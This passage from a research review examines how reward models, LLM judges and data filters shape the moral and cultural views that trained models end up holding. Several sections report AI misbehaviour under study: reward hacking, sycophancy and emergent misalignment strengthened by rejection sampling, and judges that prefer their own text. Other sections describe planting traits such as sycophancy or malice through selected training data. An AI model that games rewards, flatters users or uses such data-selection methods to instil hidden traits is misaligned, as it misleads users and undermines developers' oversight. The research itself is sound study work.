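For the "greatest thing ever" question, the word most typical of Llama was "Freedom" and the word most typical of Gemma, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

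This means the leaning began before any preference training. The team did not examine the two companies' pretraining data, so the cause could be the choice of sources, the quality filters or something else.

### How much preference data shrinks the gap

The team also trained its own reward models from the same two small base models, with identical settings. It trained some on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant without closing.

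The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. At least about 100,000 appeared to be needed to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That is large for a public dataset, and some have only 10,000 to 12,000 comparisons.

Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 comparisons are not always enough. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones did, and they still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons. The gap seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data. These experiments also tracked only one pair of values, and correcting many at once could take more data.

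### Whose survey answers reward models match

Opinion surveys allow a different test, because they record how real groups of people answered. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, the collection of US opinion polls. For a question $q$, the scores $r(q,c)$ of the possible answers become a distribution of opinion,

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

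Elle compared this distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The score drops more when a model misses by several steps on an ordered scale than when it misses by one.

How well a reward model matched people depended mostly on which model it was. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from people in many countries, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The models were more consistent in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, the seven models' rankings of groups had an average correlation of 0.67, with higher averages for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83). The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but were a relatively poor match for some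 religious groups and people with more extreme politics.

This ranking may partly reflect the method. If a model gives all the answers similar scores, the formula produces a nearly flat distribution, which will match a group whose members are spread across the options better than a group that mostly agrees, whatever the group believes. Committed believers and people at the political extremes would then match poorly even if the model had no bias against their views. Elle does not test this explanation.

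Elle prompted the reward models with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a given group, or a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effects were statistically detectable but small, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. The seven models are old by current standards, since Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024.

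### Secular answers and the pull of style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested values more directly, and on newer models. It started from the World Values Survey, which places people on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put quality of life and personal freedom first. For each of 24 topics, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two answers with opposing stances. The team then had the answers rewritten to vary their length, warmth, confidence and reading difficulty. Two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges chose between the answers.

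When the models had no information about the user, they consistently favoured secular answers. All six largely preferred answers that gave God little importance, placed less weight on respect for authority and expressed less national pride. They leaned moderately towards self-expression and differed most on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. By the study's classification, 54% of about 94,000 survey respondents held traditional values, so the models leaned away from the values of most people surveyed. On some issues, though, one of the two answers was neutral rather than opposed to the other, so part of the lean could be a preference for neutral answers.

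The team then gave the models a profile of a user's values and preferred style. In the hardest cases, one answer matched the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other had the right style but the wrong values. The models favoured the answer in the right style by an average margin of 33 percentage points, choosing it about two times in three. One of the trained reward models, Skywork-Qwen, had a margin of almost 47 points. The bias towards style persisted when the profile had four statements about values and four about style. This should have made the relevant value easier to find than in the full profile, which had roughly 200 statements about values and four about style.

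Prompting helped more here than in Elle's study. In the best case, accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with a full profile, and to over 99% with only the relevant statements. The models were newer, which may explain some of the difference. The prompts also described what a person believed, whereas Elle's mostly named a demographic group, and group membership is often a weak guide to values.

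### Values across cultures

Ghate and colleagues tested only English text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers ten cultures, each with its own language, in a benchmark called CARB. Its 8,576 prompts concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. A model has to pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

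A large Qwen model acting as a judge scored highest, at 76.5%, and the best dedicated reward model scored 73.0%. Values were the hardest of the four domains, with the least consistent results across cultures, while safety scores were uniformly high. In a separate test on everyday knowledge, the team either changed an answer's cultural content or made only surface changes, such as rewording it, changing its language or removing the culture's name. The strongest models' scores changed mainly with the content, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the surface.

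CARB treats one answer per prompt as right for a culture. A reward model that learned to prefer the benchmark's answer for Korea every time would get a perfect score, but it could still rate a Korean dissenter's answer poorly. Cultural awareness of this kind could therefore preserve variety between countries while reducing it within them.

### RewardBench scores and social bias

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether developers can avoid these problems by choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score. They tested 27 models, some of them chatbots whose preferences can be converted into reward scores. For the 24 with published RewardBench results, the table shows how closely the benchmark score tracked other measures.

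| Measure | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 (not significant) |
| Size of gender bias on a separate test | −0.09 (not significant) |

A high score is therefore a good sign for questions with an agreed answer and for stereotypes about race and religion, but not for stereotypes about gender. But the link with race and religion seems to come from the base model, since it disappeared when the researchers compared models within the same family. This fits the finding that models inherit their leanings.

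An average bias score can hide differences between types of bias. The published log-odds for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, imply that it chose anti-stereotypical sentences over stereotypical ones 36% of the time for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Over all the sentences the figure was 49%, which looks neutral. Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM, another popular model, was almost neutral in a test with male and female pronouns, but in another test it had the strongest gender stereotypes of the five models studied closely.

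The wording of the prompt can affect results more than the choice of model. On a set of everyday moral judgements, the highest-ranked model was right in 39% of pairs when the prompt was generic and in nearly 100% when the prompt stated what kind of answer to favour. Researchers who test only one wording, as in Elle's main experiments, could therefore mistake a model's misreading of the task for a preference. The agency and communion result is less vulnerable to this problem because it is based on 54 wordings.

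### Three sources of bias

Bias in a reward model's score can come from the base model, the annotators or sensitivity to style, and a single test may not distinguish these causes. If a reward model gives a sermon a low score, the base model may assign religious language a low probability, the annotators may have preferred secular answers, or the sermon may lack the headings and bullet points that the reward model favours. Researchers can separate these causes by varying one factor at a time.

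Researchers can isolate the base model's influence by keeping the comparisons the same and changing the base model, as Christian and colleagues did. A leaning that comes from the base model would remain even if the annotators were perfectly representative, unless they supplied enough comparisons to override it.

To measure the annotators' influence, researchers would keep the same base model and change the annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the mechanism mathematically. If annotators tend to choose answers that agree with the user's stated view, the best-fitting reward model scores agreement higher. The training has then worked as designed, and the slant reflects the annotators' choices. A panel drawn mostly from one religion or political camp could introduce a moral slant in the same way. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes earlier research in which the annotators'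 demographics affected the trained model's behaviour.

But reward models don't copy their annotators exactly. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model with 435 million parameters from the open project OpenAssistant. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of the pairs, the model scored the answer the annotator had rejected higher, even though it had been trained on that dataset. An earlier version, trained without the dataset, had disagreed with the annotators on about 43% of the pairs, so the training increased agreement overall. But both versions disagreed with the annotators on 18% of the pairs, and on another 8% the earlier version had agreed with them and the later one didn't.

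The paper's abstract gives the 26% for parts of the dataset where a language model also disagreed with the annotators, but its detailed results give it for all 160,800 pairs. Much of the disagreement may be noise. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the two answers in helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers often could not tell the answers apart when they read pairs themselves. The 26% also comes from a single small model, so it isn't a general rate at which reward models fail to match human values.

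Researchers isolate sensitivity to style by changing an answer's form while keeping its content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred a structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time and a longer version 60.1% of the time. It traced such preferences partly to the comparisons in the training data, so annotators' choices can also make a model sensitive to style.

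Most of the reward models in *EVALUESTEER* preferred colder text that was harder to read. Such a model could score a detached analysis above a heartfelt appeal even if it favoured neither position.

### One score for a divided population

A reward model without any of these faults would still lose information about disagreement. In the earlier example, a 60/40 split between answers A and B gave a gap of about 0.41 between their scores. The same gap could come from a population in which everyone is almost indifferent and picks A 60% of the time, or from one in which 60% of people are firmly committed to A and 40% to B. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether dropping B would bother hardly anyone or 40% of people.

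The second kind of population is fairly common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analysed datasets in which several people judged each item, and found that their judgements often formed separate clusters instead of varying slightly around an average.

A third answer makes the loss easier to see. Suppose A and B are opposing answers to a moral question, and C is a compromise that supporters of A and B both find nearly as good as their own answer. The table shows how each side would rate the answers out of 10. The last column gives the share of comparisons each answer wins, averaged over the other two answers.

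| Answer | Rating by the 60% | Rating by the 40% | Average rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The compromise has by far the best average rating, but the reward model gives A the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by the last column, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. This voting rule is called the Borda count. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so the model can't learn how intensely each camp dislikes the other's answer. Rejection sampling would keep A and discard both the minority's answer and the compromise.

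The scores don't reliably reflect the majority's view either. If a poor answer D replaces C, the 60% rank the answers A, B, D, and the 40%, who object to A above all, rank them B, D, A. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with D, for an average of 70%. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so B gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. Which side of a moral dispute scores higher can therefore depend on which other answers are in the comparison data.

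Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the minority has more at stake. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer to read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant mentions it less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. The reward model can't correct for this because its input doesn't include who gave each judgement.

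Before training, developers often replace the individual judgements on each pair with a majority vote, which makes the population look more united than it is. If five people drawn at random from the 60/40 population judge each pair, the majority picks A 68% of the time, and the best-fitting gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77.

Reward models can favour one answer almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found clearly conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons and 24% in one of 12,000. They trained a reward model to predict combined ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points where some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Reward models trained on every individual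 judgement also failed to separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

The most common cause of these disagreements was how long an answer should be. Other causes included layout and unclear requests, and some annotators disagreed about when a chatbot should refuse. Because most of the disagreements were not moral, the percentages don't show how often people are divided over values, but they do show that standard reward models can clearly favour one answer where people are split.

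Some newer designs give an answer a range of scores or learn separate scores for different groups, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes. But most methods still assume a single underlying reward and treat disagreement as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (October 2026).

### From short answers to documents

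All these tests scored short texts: single words, survey options, sentences and chatbot replies. A developer who used a reward model to choose web documents would have to supply a prompt, because a web page is not a reply to anything, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results show how much scores can depend on the prompt. The model would also have to compare pages on unrelated subjects, whereas the tests compared answers to the same question.

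The size of a leaning may not carry over to web pages either. Ghate and colleagues used pairs of texts written to differ only in stance and style, which makes a preference about values easy to detect. Web pages also differ in subject, accuracy, length and purpose, and those differences might account for most of the variation in scores. The difference of 0.4 standard deviations between Llama-based and Gemma-based models can't be used in the earlier bell-curve example to predict retention rates, because it compares how two families of models rank words. The example requires the difference between two groups of documents under one filter, which none of these studies measured.

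The findings apply more directly to rejection sampling, in which a reward model ranks several answers to the same prompt. If a user asks whether children should obey their parents and the candidate answers disagree, a bias toward secular values or cold prose could decide which answer enters the training data. But the reward model can only choose among the answers it receives, so if the model that generates them always takes the same side, the minority view is missing before scoring begins.

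## What models learn when another model selects their data

A bias in a reward model's scores matters only if it changes the model trained on the answers the reward model picks. To test this, researchers have to train one model on answers that a reward model selected and another on unselected answers, and compare them. Few studies do this, and the ones described here measured faults such as flattery, not moral outlook. Other experiments train on text that a model wrote, or on one side of a disagreement that the researchers chose themselves. They show how narrow data affects a model, but not whether a filter would narrow the data.

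### Rejection sampling with a reward model

The most direct test comes from Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They started with models in which they had deliberately produced a fault, because it is easier to see whether training strengthens a fault that is already there. They studied four:

- reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests;
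- emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad ones, such as risky financial advice;
- spurious correlation, or relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance;
- sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

The researchers then applied rejection sampling to each faulty model, using a public reward model from the Skywork family to choose among its answers to new prompts. They repeated this five times with each of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 20 runs per fault. In a control without selection, each model wrote one answer per prompt and trained on it. The table shows how many runs reduced each fault and the average change in its frequency, in percentage points.

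| Fault | Runs reduced, reward model selecting | Average change | Runs reduced, no selection | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

When the reward model selected the data, only the result for sycophancy was clear. If training were equally likely to raise or lower a fault, a split at least as uneven as 2 in 20 would occur about four times in 10,000. The result for reward hacking could easily be due to chance, and emergent misalignment fell by only half a point on average.

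For the first three faults, the results with and without selection are nearly the same, so the reward model's choices seem to have added little. Training the model on its own answers was enough to change it. Sycophancy is the exception, but the difference between 2 and 6 runs out of 20 is not decisive (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24). The control's models also always wrote the most likely next word, whereas getting several different answers to one prompt requires some randomness, so selection was not the only difference. Of the other methods that Africa and Mani compared directly with this control, only one raised sycophancy significantly more, and it kept an answer only if the model gave a consistent one in another format.

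The experiment therefore shows that rejection sampling can make a sycophantic model slightly more sycophantic, and suggests but does not prove that the selection is responsible. It covers only a narrow kind of sycophancy. In a typical test, the user proposes 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6, and the test checks whether the model agrees. Sycophancy about moral opinions may behave differently, since there is often no correct answer to discourage agreement.

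The effects also depend on the starting model's training and size. Across five methods that did not use the reward model, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the purely pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Developers who apply rejection sampling to a finished chat model might therefore see no increase in sycophancy. The same five methods usually reduced reward hacking in the smaller models, but they never did in ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points.

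### When picking the best answer changes the mix of views

Africa and Mani also proved when selection will make a fault more common. Their proof works for any property that an answer either has or lacks, so it applies equally to taking a secular position. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that have the property. If a developer generates $k$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, $S_{(k)}$, then

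$$P(\text{kept answer has the property})=\mathbb E\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big].$$

If the share rises with the score, selection makes the property more common, and increasing $k$ strengthens the effect. If the share falls with the score, selection makes the property rarer. If the share is the same at every score, selection doesn't change how common the property is, however many answers the developer generates.

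Suppose a model's answers to a question about family duty are half secular and half religious, but 60% of the answers in the upper half of the scores are secular. Keeping the higher-scoring of two answers raises the secular share to 55%, and keeping the best of eight raises it to almost 60%. The share can't exceed 60%, because even the highest-scoring answers are only 60% secular. But if 90% of the top-scoring tenth were secular, keeping the best of a hundred would leave a religious answer only about one time in ten. The effect of selection therefore depends on the mix of views at the very top of the scores, which an average preference across all answers may not reveal.

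Africa and Mani plotted the share of faulty answers against the answers' scores for three scoring methods, two faults and two model sizes. The curves were mostly flat, and the share usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores. In one test of reward hacking, generating a single answer worked about as well as choosing among 16, or better. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the changes came from training on a new distribution of text, not from choosing between answers.

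The curves did not cover the Skywork reward model or any moral question. A curve for religious outlook would probably be steeper, since all six models that Ghate and colleagues tested largely preferred secular answers. But those answers came in pairs written to oppose each other, while a chatbot's own answers to one question may all take the same side.

Africa and Mani suggest that training entrenches behaviour that stays the same from one answer to the next. They compared answers written by a small and a large model during the selection step and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. By analogy, a chatbot's stock answer to a moral question might become more entrenched while its rarer, more varied answers faded, though the experiments did not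 test this.

### A trait passed on through selection alone

In rejection sampling, one model writes new text and another selects from it. Two studies from 2026 isolated the effect of selection by using existing text unchanged.

Research on data selected by models builds on a 2025 finding about text generated by models. Researchers instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it began to name the same animal as its favourite. This effect, called subliminal learning, appears most consistently when both models derive from the same base model.

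Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects through data selection alone. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with an ordinary dataset of comparisons, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer. A model rates how well each comparison fits a description of the desired trait, and the researchers keep only the best-fitting ones. Most of these have no visible connection to the trait. In one demonstration, the original dataset contained no Spanish, yet a model trained on the selected subset replied in Spanish. The researchers report that the same subset also affects models with different architectures.

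Almost any comparison leans very slightly towards or away from a given trait. These leanings mostly cancel out in a random subset, but they add up in a selected subset because they point the same way.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the procedure on Tulu 2.5, a public dataset. They used a one-billion-parameter Olmo model to score 740,000 comparisons, then kept 25,000 to encourage sycophancy and another 25,000 to encourage malice towards people. They trained five models on each subset using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model. The five included the model used for scoring and three from other developers. Training on the selected comparisons increased the intended trait relative to both the original models and models trained on random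 comparisons.

The 25,000 comparisons kept are the top 3.4% of 740,000. If the leanings follow a bell curve, the kept comparisons lean towards the trait by an average of about 2.2 standard deviations, which adds up to about 55,000 standard deviations. In a random subset of the same size, the sum would typically be around 160 in either direction.

A quality filter's score may be weakly related to a hidden trait even if the developer isn't selecting for one. If the correlation between score and leaning were 0.1, the sum would be a tenth as large, about 5,500, or roughly 35 times what chance would produce. The calculation shows that a filter could have a consistent effect even if a person reading the kept examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. It doesn't show how large the sum must be to change a model's behaviour.

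This is limited evidence about ordinary filters. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry a trait, although they point to early evidence of similar effects in other data. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on collections of example answers than on comparisons, because such collections are less varied and already push the model in some other direction. Rejection sampling produces example answers, so it may be less prone to this effect.

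### Judges that prefer their own text

Developers often have a language model choose between texts that different models wrote. If that model favors its own writing, the selected data will contain more of its style and more of whatever opinions usually come with that style. But a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better, so counting how often it does so doesn't measure bias.

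*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two others, from OpenAI and Google, scored every answer out of 10. The team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked its own answer both times. The team subtracted the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer when neither was its own, to allow for general tastes such as a liking for long answers.

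Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, picking its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, picking its own in 19% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 42%.

Some of the negative results rest on little evidence. DeepSeek-R1 picked its own answer in both orders in under 1% of pairs, but its baseline was only about 10%, which suggests that it usually changed its verdict when the order changed. The definition of equal quality also depends on the preferences of the two scoring models. When three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs.

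Training data can change how strongly a judge model prefers its own text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers to the same questions from three sources: itself, four small models including itself, and people. Nobody selected the answers by score, so the experiment tests the effect of generated text rather than filtering. The resulting judges then compared summaries that the four models and people had written of 100 news articles.

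The second column of the table gives the judge's average score for its own summaries minus its average score for the others, where 0 means no preference. The third column, calculated from the study's published figures, gives the judge's average probability of choosing a human summary over a model's.

| Fine-tuning data | Preference for own summaries | Probability of choosing the human summary |
|---|---|---|
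| None | 0.258 | 5% |
| Its own answers | 0.193 | 21% |
| Four models' answers | 0.159 | 25% |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 51% |

Training the judge on its own answers reduced its self-preference, which counts against the idea that such training inevitably increases it. After training on human answers, the judge chose summaries from every source almost exactly half the time. This result is less encouraging than it looks, because the judge would do the same if it had lost the ability to tell the summaries apart. Schaffelder and Gatt did not control for quality, so the human summaries may also have been worse.

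The result in the bottom row doesn't hold for the larger judge they tested, Llama 3.1 70B. By the same calculation, it chose the human summary less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and about 10% of the time after training on human answers. A developer who used such a judge to choose between human and machine writing could therefore lose nearly all the human writing, along with any moral views found mainly in it.

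### How selection, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning narrow a model

A model can lose a view because selection removed it from the data or because later training weakened it. For example, a model might answer a question with A and B equally often, while a reward model has learned from annotators who prefer A by 60% to 40%. The reward model's scores for the two answers then differ by about 0.41, as explained earlier.

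In rejection sampling, the size of the reward gap makes no difference, even if it is only 0.01. The developer keeps B only if every candidate is B, so B's share of the data is 25% with two candidates, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap does matter. The standard method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

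$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and a higher $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. When $\beta$ is 1, the model in the example gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, exactly like the annotators. When $\beta$ is 4, B's share falls to 16%, and when it is 10, to less than 2%.

In theory, ordinary fine-tuning reproduces the mix in its data. If 40% of the training answers are B, a perfectly fitted model will give B a probability of 40%. Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens in practice. Neither used a reward model to select data, so the effects they found would add to those of selection.

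### Training on one side of a disagreement

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied what happens when only one side of a value contrast is left in the training data. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. The questions covered six contrasts, such as putting the individual first versus putting the group first, and the team trained separate copies of each model towards each side.

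The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model. They also used direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama. Because they decided which side to reward, the experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of any filter.

After training on a small fraction of the fine-tuning data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two subjects the team had left out of training. The shift also appeared in free-form answers, although the models had been trained only on multiple-choice questions.

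A strong default need not be a problem if users can easily override it, so the researchers also described one of the two values in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. At first the models followed the prompt for either value. As training continued, they increasingly favoured the value they had been trained towards, whichever one the prompt described. With direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, weakening the penalty for departing from the original model made the models even less responsive to the prompt.

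The models could have been ignoring the instruction or unable to identify the answer it called for. To find out which, the team asked them only to identify the answer that expressed a given value. This ability declined at about the same rate, and on most of the questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the right answer.

The team then fine-tuned the worst-affected Llama models on identification questions alone. The models' scores for identifying the answers and for following instructions both rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers stayed largely the same. The two kinds of question used similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. But the models recovered quickly, which suggests that the earlier training had made the knowledge hard to use without erasing it.

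O'Brien and colleagues found that a prompt can supply knowledge a model lacks, but this may work less well for a missing moral view if training has also pushed the model hard towards the opposite view.

The setup is deliberately extreme. In the main experiments, every training example favoured the same side, whereas real post-training combines many aims and sources. Models also lost the opposing view more slowly in free text, where some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it. A filter that removed most but not all of one side would probably have a milder effect.

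### Varied answers in, uniform answers out

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used one-sided data, but in *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) deliberately used varied data and their models still became more uniform. They fine-tuned six open models on real answers to 31 World Values Survey questions from 20 people in each of 14 countries, making sure the answers differed. They then had the models answer as other respondents, based on descriptions including country, age, sex, class and education.

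The table compares the models before and after fine-tuning with the people surveyed. The "after" column also covers versions trained without the American and Australian respondents. The first row measures how much answers differ between people from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | People | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between countries | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
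| Answers matching the most common human choice | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |
| Number of different options used per question | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |

After fine-tuning, every model matched individual respondents better, with gains of 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but most of the variety in the answers disappeared. The average model chose little more than one option per question, whichever respondent it was simulating. As a result, the models matched some people less well. For one description of a Nigerian respondent, the match with the Qwen models fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

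A model can match people's answers better while varying less, because always giving the most common answer is a good way to guess. Suppose that 60% of people who fit a description choose one option and 40% choose another. A model that always gives the first option will be right 60% of the time, while one that gives each option as often as people do will be right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$). Demographic details are weak predictors of values, so even an excellent guesser would give more uniform answers than real people. Part of the lost variety therefore comes from guessing well, and some of it may remain in the probabilities that the models assign to answers they don't give.

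Good guessing doesn't fully explain the models' answers. Asked whether they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all of the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that the models defaulted to an option close to most people's answers, but "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on the study's own measure, which gives partial credit for near misses.

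Keeping minority views in a filtered dataset doesn't guarantee that the trained model will express them. An audit of the data alone would have found these survey answers suitably diverse. The team tested only fine-tuning on short survey answers, not preference-based methods or longer text.

### Training towards a chosen mix of views

Narrowing of this kind follows partly from what developers train for, and they can change the objective. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to reinforcement learning, which grows as the model's mix of views moves away from a target set by the developer. They proved that in the ideal case this changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the model still favours the ones with higher rewards. The resulting share of view $v$ is

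$$p(v)\propto p_{\text{RL}}(v)^{1-\alpha}\,q(v)^{\alpha},$$

where $p_{\text{RL}}$ is the share that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce, $q$ is the target, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 as the new penalty gets stronger. If ordinary training would leave a view with 2% of the answers and the target is 50%, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives it about 12.5%.

In two preliminary tests, a Llama model learned to favour the rewarded side of one cultural value while its answers on another moved closer to the target. The method uses a language model to judge which view each answer expresses, so a bias in that judge would distort the mix. Someone also has to choose the target, which is a moral and political decision that the mathematics does not determine.

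The method also can't restore views that selection has removed entirely. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces, and under the formula, a view that starts with a share of zero stays at zero unless $\alpha$ is 1. A developer who wants a rare view to survive has to keep it in the data first.

### Leaving bad behaviour out of the data

Longpre and colleagues' results on toxicity suggested that a model may need examples of unwanted behaviour in its pretraining data to recognise that behaviour, which is an objection to leaving them all out. Dierking and colleagues' results support this objection. Their models, trained on data in which only one side's answers were rewarded, became unable to tell which answer expressed the other side's values.

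A model can learn to recognise a behaviour without learning to do it. Developers could include unwanted behaviour in the training data as something to identify or criticise, but leave it out of the examples the model is meant to imitate. The identification training in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* worked roughly this way, restoring the models' understanding of the opposing value without changing most of their default answers.

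But those models had learned about both sides during pretraining, so they needed little further data. A model whose pretraining data excluded one side might need far more. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, did not fully learn the missing biology when fine-tuned on it. The reply is therefore more convincing for data selected after pretraining than for the pretraining corpus.

A developer filtering a pretraining corpus would have to remove texts that recommend bad behaviour while keeping the histories, court reports and condemnations that describe it. Harm filters often fail to make this distinction.

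## What happens when filtered models build the next filter

Most of the experiments described so far cover a single round, in which someone selects data and trains a model on it. In practice, the trained model may help select data for its successor. Each round is a filter generation, and a bias in one generation can carry over into the next.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta worked this way when it built Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers wrote quality requirements, used the chat version of Llama 2 to label whether web documents met them, and trained a small, fast classifier on those labels. This was one of several quality classifiers they experimented with. They also used Llama 2's labels to train classifiers that find pages with code and mathematical reasoning, and they ranked non-English documents with a multilingual classifier based on Llama 2.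 The paper's account of web filtering doesn't give the wording of the requirements or the share of documents each classifier removed.

The chain continued when a Llama 3 chat model rated the pages used to build FineWeb-Edu. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes another filter, built on one of Google's Gemma 3 models, that scored a version of FineWeb-Edu for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. To pass, a document had to reach a threshold on all three, and 16% of the 322 million documents did. FineWeb-Edu itself keeps just under 9% of FineWeb, so only about 1.4% of FineWeb's text would pass both filters. If each filter had the half-step bias from the earlier bell-curve example and their errors were otherwise unrelated, texts from group A would be about six times as likely as texts from group B to pass both.

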